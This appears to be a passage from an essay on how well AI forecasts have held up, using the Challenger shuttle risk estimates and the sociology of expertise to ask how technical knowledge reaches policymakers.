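Readers may also have noticed this scenario only because it turned out well. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander wrote of Kokotajlo's 2021 forecasts, "He got it all right", before listing some exceptions. A scenario that failed would not have received such an introduction. If a hundred people had each written a scenario, each with a 3% chance of doing this well by luck, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95%.

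Nobody has counted how many comparable scenarios people wrote in 2021, but there were probably far fewer than a hundred. Kokotajlo's post quotes the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who wanted someone to write a year-by-year account because he could hardly write one himself. Kokotajlo also challenged his critics to produce an equally detailed but more accurate scenario from 2021, and neither Spicer nor Collier mentions one.

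Forecasters who publish and grade all their predictions offer a fairer comparison. The State of AI Report (2026), a yearly review run by investors, has graded 69 of its forecasts, each made about a year ahead. With half credit for partial successes, it scored 57%, and Kokotajlo scores 67% on Spicer's grades. The graders and the difficulty of the questions differ, so the gap is little evidence that Kokotajlo is the better forecaster. Some predictions in another celebrated forecast, the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, have clearly been wrong. Aschenbrenner expected secret algorithms to give American companies a lasting lead, but *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* puts the leading Chinese models only three to six months behind.

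The best way to check whether a forecaster was lucky is to look at their next forecast, because it wasn't singled out for having proved accurate. Kokotajlo's next was *AI 2027*, which predicted faster progress than has happened, but Todd ranks it among the most accurate forecasts he compared. This counts in Kokotajlo's favour, though two forecasts are a small sample and the boldest claims in both are about 2027 and later.

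Kokotajlo may not have needed rare insight to make his forecast. When Thane (2025), who had read both scenarios, asked how speculative the first had seemed in 2021, Kokotajlo recalled that people he knew at Anthropic and OpenAI had thought it about right. If he remembers accurately, some of the people building AI already expected much the same future, and he wrote it down with dates. A philosopher could make a good capability forecast, but it probably helped that he knew what the engineers were thinking.

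### Whether the skill carries over to politics

In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argues that forecasters like Kokotajlo earned their reputations while the future of AI depended mostly on technology. Their advantage came from taking straight lines on logarithmic graphs seriously, even when the results sounded like science fiction. Nardo expects politics, economics and culture to matter more from now on, and no graph shows what Democrats will come to think about AI's dangers or whether the United States and China will negotiate.

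The record mostly supports this. The 2021 scenario did worst on propaganda and the divided internet, and *AI 2027* was wrong about the Chinese government. AI Digest's respondents, a separate group, also forecast test scores well and public concern badly. But there are exceptions, since Kokotajlo foresaw the conflict over chip exports and misjudged the building of chip factories.

Nardo also points out that *AI 2027* is less precise than the 2021 scenario, although a team spent months on it and looked only two years ahead. This is weaker evidence, because politics may not explain the difference in precision. Kokotajlo told Collier that the newer scenario has to cover more technological changes, including AI systems that keep learning while in use and completely new designs.

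The argument also doesn't show that anyone else would forecast the politics better. Collier remembers that even sceptics expected AI to cause a flood of misinformation. The National Intelligence Council, with its long list of political scientists, was worried about the same thing.

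## How estimates change between engineers and decision-makers: the space shuttle and the AI laboratories

Kokotajlo knew people at the companies building AI, so he could hear directly from engineers what they expected. A minister or the head of an agency usually hears it from a manager, who may have heard it from another manager. An estimate can change a great deal as it passes through these managers, and the best-known example comes from the American space shuttle.

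In January 1986 the shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. A rubber seal called an O-ring had failed in a joint of one of the two solid-fuel boosters. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the shuttle and its crew. He reports in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers estimated about 1 in 100, and management estimated 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expect to lose only one.

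### How NASA arrived at two figures

The engineers' figure is close to estimates based on earlier rocket flights. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had to decide whether the shuttle should carry explosive charges so that controllers could destroy it if it fell towards a city. He found that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights had failed, or about 1 in 24. Many failures happened on the first flights of new designs, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature rocket. Careful inspection might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Ullian settled on about 1 in 100.

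Senior NASA officials told Ullian that the shuttle was too safe to need the charges. In a 1985 safety document, NASA argued that the chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0" because the shuttle carried people, and that crewed programmes relied on engineering judgement rather than numerical probabilities.

Jones explains in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* that NASA needed a risk study because a shuttle was due to launch a spacecraft containing plutonium. The study found that solid-fuel boosters had failed about once in 40 launches, but NASA decided to assume 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 10,000. The Air Force objected that the study had gathered failure data and then disregarded it, apparently on the sponsor's instructions. NASA's Johnson Space Center later did its own analysis and put the probability of a booster failure at 1 in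 100,000.

Management may not have had a single figure. Bryan O'Connor, who later directed shuttle operations, told the *Los Angeles Times* that NASA's estimate before Challenger was 1 in 10,000 ("Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride").

NASA also had some reason to distrust risk calculations. During the Apollo programme, one analysis put the chance of success below 5%, and the agency's administrator stopped such work because he feared the numbers would do irreparable harm. Apollo then landed six crews on the Moon and brought them all home, so a manager in the 1970s could understandably have concluded that the analysts were too pessimistic. Jones, however, thinks that awareness of the danger made Apollo's engineers exceptionally careful, and that the shuttle's designers accepted too much risk because nobody was calculating it any more.

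### The shuttle's final record

Shuttles flew 135 missions between 1981 and 2011, and two ended in the loss of the shuttle, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, a rate of about 1 in 68. If every flight carried the same risk *p*, the chance of no losses would be (1 − p)^135 and the chance of exactly one would be 135 × p × (1 − p)^134. Subtracting both from 1 gives the chance of at least two losses.

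| Estimated risk per flight | Expected losses in 135 flights | Chance of at least two losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (engineers) | 1.35 | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 (O'Connor's account) | 0.0135 | About 1 in 11,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 (management) | 0.00135 | About 1 in 1.1 million |

The engineers were clearly right and the managers wrong, but the Brier score, the usual measure of forecast accuracy, hardly shows it. Over the 135 flights, a constant forecast of 1 in 100 scores 0.0146 and one of 1 in 100,000 scores 0.0148, because almost every flight succeeded and both sides gave success a probability of at least 99%. The logarithmic score separates them much better, at 0.078 against 0.171. An agency that uses Brier scores to check its advisers' estimates of rare disasters could miss a thousandfold disagreement.

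The engineers were too optimistic about the early flights, though. In 2011 NASA recalculated the risk of losing a shuttle at each stage of the programme, using what it had learned in thirty years. The recalculated risk for the first launch was 1 in 12, according to *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014). *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) reports that the risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights, because engineers had not dealt with the main causes. At 1 in 12 per flight, the chance of completing 24 flights without a loss, as NASA did before Challenger, is about 12%.

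These figures depend on hindsight, since the people who built the model knew which parts had failed. But they show why even a careful engineer can be too confident. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that a detailed analysis just before Challenger's last flight would have found only a fifth of the risk. The rest came from faults that nobody had noticed or taken seriously enough. Similarly, nuclear engineers' first full risk study predicted one melted reactor core in 20,000 years of reactor operation, but the world has had three in about 15,000.

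### Engineers who disagreed with one another

Feynman wondered whether the gap between engineers and managers was limited to the boosters, so he asked about the main engines too. He described in a lecture (Feynman, 1987) asking three engineers and their manager to write down the chance that an engine failure would end a flight. The engineers all wrote about 1 in 200. The manager, who had trained as an engineer, first wrote that he couldn't quantify it, and when pressed said 1 in 100,000.

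Feynman's 1986 appendix adds estimates from two other groups.

| Who made the estimate | Chance that the engines end a flight |
|---|---|
| An independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| NASA engineers at the Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

Rocketdyne's engineers, who built the engines, put the risk of failure about thirty times lower than the NASA engineers who oversaw them did. No shuttle was ever lost because of its main engines, but even if the NASA engineers' estimate of 1 in 300 was correct, there was a 64% chance of such a record, so it doesn't settle which engineers were right. A rate of 2 in 100 now looks too high. Rocketdyne's engineers may have had better information, or they may have found it hard to think badly of their own product.

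### Why the managers were so confident

Feynman suspected that money was the cause. In his theory, NASA had to persuade Congress to pay for something else after the Moon landings, so it exaggerated how cheaply and how often the shuttle would fly. Its leaders then preferred not to hear from engineers who knew this was impossible, because they could make their case to Congress more honestly if they didn't know. Feynman admitted that many people had told him the theory was wrong.

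The sociologist Diane Vaughan, whose work Jones summarises, concluded that the managers had made mistakes rather than broken rules. Boosters kept coming back with partly burnt O-rings, and each safe return made the damage seem more normal. On one flight, hot gas burned into a ring to a depth of a third of its radius. A test had shown that a ring would fail only when cut three times as deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to finding a crack a third of the way through a beam in a new bridge. The rings were not supposed to burn at all, so the burns meant that nobody understood the joint.

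Standards for the engines slipped in a similar way. Two sample engines originally had to run for twice as long as the limit NASA wanted to certify. For the turbine blades in one of the fuel pumps, NASA eventually set a limit of 1,375 seconds, a running time at which inspectors had already found a cracked blade. Officials then argued that only a complete break counted as a failure, and no blade had broken.

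Honest managers would have fixed the problem if Feynman was right, but would probably have made the same mistakes if Vaughan was right. The loss of Columbia is some evidence for Vaughan. By then NASA had reorganised its safety work, but it again kept flying with a known fault, this time foam that broke off the fuel tank and hit the shuttle.

A division between engineers and managers doesn't always distort estimates. Feynman found no such distortion among the people responsible for the shuttle's flight software. A separate group tested every new version the way a suspicious customer would, and managers and engineers took any error it found very seriously.

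### The certainty trough

In *The Certainty Trough* (1998), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie argues that people's uncertainty about a technology depends on how far they are from making it. In his scheme, the people who make it know its faults and are fairly uncertain about it. Those one step away, who rely on it or manage it but didn't make it, are the least uncertain. People further out, who distrust the organisation behind it or support a rival technology, are the most uncertain. A graph of uncertainty against distance therefore dips in the middle rather than rising steadily, and MacKenzie called the dip the **certainty trough**.

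MacKenzie's idea of the certainty trough grew out of his research on the accuracy of nuclear missiles. *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), a reading group's notes, describes how people used estimates of accuracy in political disputes. Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president in 1964, campaigned on the claim that the missiles had never had a rigorous test. Goldwater was an Air Force reserve general who favoured bombers, so he had a reason to look for faults in the missiles and enough knowledge to find real ones.

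NASA's managers fit the middle of the graph well. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Behind the climate hype*, the climate scientist Katharine Hayhoe says that the more you know about models, the less you trust them, which also fits well.

Other climate modellers fit the pattern less well. Lahsen interviewed them and watched them work, and found that they were sometimes worse than the users of their models at spotting the flaws. Makers and users were also hard to tell apart, because people at several sites contribute to one model. Rocketdyne's engineers don't fit the pattern well either, since they should have been less confident than the NASA staff who received their engines, but were not.

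The trough also fits existing machines better than machines people hope to build. Shuttle engineers had seen burnt rings and cracked blades, but Chris Urmson couldn't list the rare situations that Google's driverless cars had not yet encountered. Builders may therefore judge the reliability of their current product well and still be far too confident about when the next one will be ready.

### Being able to discuss the work

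MacKenzie's graph places people by their distance from the work, but two people at the same distance may understand the work very differently. In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish **contributory expertise**, the ability to do the work of a field, from **interactional expertise**, the ability to discuss that work competently with the people who do it. People acquire interactional expertise mostly by talking with practitioners for a long time.

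Collins tested this on himself. He had studied gravitational-wave physicists for more than thirty years without working as one. In 2006 he and a gravitational-wave physicist each answered seven questions about the field, and nine other physicists tried to tell which answers were his. Seven couldn't decide, and two picked Collins as the physicist.

This striking result comes from one unusually well-prepared man. It shows that someone can learn to answer a specialist's questions without doing the specialist's job, but not that they can predict what the field will discover. Few officials could spend thirty years, as he did, learning to talk to one group of scientists.

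Still, the distinction helps to explain earlier cases. The academics who found the gap in the European AI Act needed to understand what GPT-3 could do and who could change it, but they didn't need to be able to train it. Interactional expertise may also explain why the expert panel's policy staff made forecasts similar to the builders'. A legislator who sees one briefing a month has neither kind of expertise.

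Interactional expertise also goes out of date. Collins could keep up because the physicists let him into their conversations. If the most important work on AI moves into private discussions at a few companies, outsiders will become fluent in an older version of the subject.

### What the AI laboratories know in 2026

The leading laboratories can use a model for weeks or months before anyone else sees it. They also have records of their training runs and know what customers ask their models to do. Outsiders mostly work from public tests and from company reports that leave out sensitive details. OpenAI did not publish its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly its base models predict unseen text, until November 2026. Before then, outsiders who wanted to extrapolate the trend had to infer it from test scores and older research.

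One forecaster in Steinhardt's contest knew a test score early, and such knowledge can determine a short-range capability forecast. The expert panel can't show how much this kind of access helps in general, because everyone received the same background data.

Access to unreleased models helps much less with predicting adoption. Using such a model would not have shown the machine-learning experts in METR's trial how much time programmers spend checking its output.

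Builders' financial interests and enthusiasm can also distort what they report. An AI company benefits from making its next model sound powerful if it needs investors, and safe if it wants to avoid regulation. At NASA, the need for money and the wish to look competent both favoured a low estimate of risk. In AI these motives can conflict, so it's harder to know how to correct for them.

Sanger and Volz reported a pattern quite unlike NASA's in September 2026. More than 1,300 computer scientists had called for the industry to slow down. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of mass extinction over the next decade above 10%. Jacob Coxon, an engineer there, resigned in protest at the speed of development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then also called for a global slowdown, and the heads of rival companies supported him. When a reporter asked President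 Trump whether he had any concerns about AI causing human extinction, he said he had none.

MacKenzie's trough loosely fits this case. The president was relying on AI to keep the United States ahead of China, and he was far more confident than many of the people making it. But this evidence comes from a few prominent voices, and Sanger and Volz note that many computer scientists think the warnings are exaggerated. Ullian also had a record of nearly 2,900 flights to draw on, while nobody has a comparable record for human extinction.

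Critics attribute the warnings to self-interest. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called Coxon's warning a media operation meant to bring about onerous regulation. Jensen Huang blamed the cybersecurity industry for the latest fears, though he has an interest too, because his company, Nvidia, sells AI chips. An engineer who resigns gives up a well-paid job, which makes the warning more credible. But resigning doesn't remove another bias, because people who expect AI to become very powerful are more likely to join a laboratory.

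A government has less need to trust anyone's motives if it asks builders for measurements as well as conclusions. Ullian's count of failed rockets was useful whether or not people trusted his judgement.

### Technical staff, outside evaluators and disclosure

Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government set up in 2023, employs researchers and engineers, some of them from AI companies. They test leading models, sometimes before release, so ministers can hear about a model from someone who has used it and doesn't work for its maker. The staff can also tell which of a company's claims to question. They are not fully independent, because they need the companies' cooperation for early access, and those who came from AI companies may still share their former employers' enthusiasm.

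The shuttle offers some evidence that outsiders with technical skill improve an estimate. Before the accident, the Air Force reviewed NASA's risk study and, from the same data, estimated that the boosters would fail around 1 time in 100. This was much closer to the truth than NASA's assumptions. But the correction didn't change NASA's decisions, so an independent estimate may be accurate and still have no effect.

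Outside evaluators also help by publishing measurements that everyone can use. The expert panel's question about the length of software tasks was possible only because METR had measured successive AI systems by the same method. A company's report on a single new model is much less useful to a forecaster, since it may use different tests from the previous report.

Disclosure rules could supply more of these measurements. Much of the documentation that the European AI Act requires goes to officials and business customers rather than the public. A California law passed in 2025 required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and reports on new models, but let them remove trade secrets and details that might endanger security. Trump's 2026 executive order created a weaker American system, in which companies may volunteer a new model for a 30-day safety review and openly released models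 are exempt.

The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 as a permanent source of its own technical advice, and the office produced about 750 reports before Congress stopped funding it in 1995. One of its best-known judgements came in a 1984 paper by the physicist Ashton Carter on President Reagan's plan for a defence against nuclear missiles. Carter concluded that the prospect of a perfect or near-perfect defence was too remote to be a basis for national policy, and forty years later the United States still had no such defence.

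People remember this forecast partly because it was right, so it doesn't prove that the office worked. Nobody seems to have scored the office's other forecasts, and many of its reports set out options without predicting anything. There are good reasons to expect the newer remedies, technical staff and disclosure, to improve governments' forecasts of AI, especially over short periods, but no one has compared a government's forecasts with and without them.

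### The case against deferring to technologists

Some critics think governments already listen to technologists too much. Mittelsteadt (2023), in *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy*, found that 22 of the 26 members of the committee that advised the White House on AI were technologists, academic computer scientists or Silicon Valley executives. Days after Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed licences for powerful models, Pennsylvania legislators introduced a bill to study the idea.

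Mittelsteadt, a computer scientist, accepts that agencies need more technical staff but objects to putting technologists in charge of questions that belong to other fields. His main example is a task force that Congress created to plan a shared national supply of computing power and data for AI researchers. The law required its 12 leaders to be technical experts. They wrote a 104-page report that described the proposed service in detail but included only two paragraphs on the problem the service was meant to solve.

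That problem was largely economic, since the service made sense only if the cost of computing was keeping researchers and small companies out of AI. Mittelsteadt cites market research suggesting that cost was usually not the obstacle. His evidence is thin, and he doesn't claim the service was a bad idea. But the example shows how capable engineers can answer the part of a question they know how to answer and assume the rest.

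By 2026, the American government hardly deferred to the scientists asking it to slow AI down, and technology executives had more influence. Michael Garcia, a former official at the federal cybersecurity agency, told Sanger and Volz that when executives heard of a possible new policy, they would call the president to object, which could stop the policy. An official who wants technical advice would probably do better to consult the engineers and an economist.

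### Good predictions that don't become policy

Better forecasts may not lead to better decisions. In *Powerless Predictions*, written a month after *AI 2027* appeared, the policy writer Anton Leicht complains that people who take advanced AI seriously make good predictions and then ignore them when planning their campaigns. In his view, many people forecast AI or draft policies, but almost nobody works out what the forecasts mean for political strategy.

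Leicht argues that campaigners for AI safety in 2023 and 2024 failed to prepare for several developments. As AI became more valuable, governments became less willing to restrict it. Close ties to one political party left President Biden's executive order on AI vulnerable when the other party took power. Rules based on training computation became less precise, which Leicht thinks contributed to the governor's veto of a Californian AI safety bill. He says campaigners also exaggerated the immediate dangers and lost credibility when the harm didn't occur.

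Leicht believes they could have anticipated all this from what forecasters were already predicting. That is plausible for training computation, which had a measurable trend, but less convincing for the politics, which has repeatedly surprised the same forecasters. Leicht also wrote knowing how the campaigns had ended.

Leicht argues that timing matters more in AI than in most fields, because politicians have few fixed positions on it and will act only during short periods after a shock, such as a serious misuse or a sudden loss of jobs. An organisation that starts drafting proposals after the shock will be too late. He therefore wants each organisation to bet on one prediction and prepare for it thoroughly. A group that expects AI to destroy jobs first, for example, should ally with trade unions now.

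If different groups plan around different forecasts, at least one should be ready for whatever happens. But each group would also face a problem that NASA's managers had, because an organisation that has chosen its allies, hired its staff and raised its money based on one forecast will find it very hard to admit that the forecast is wrong.
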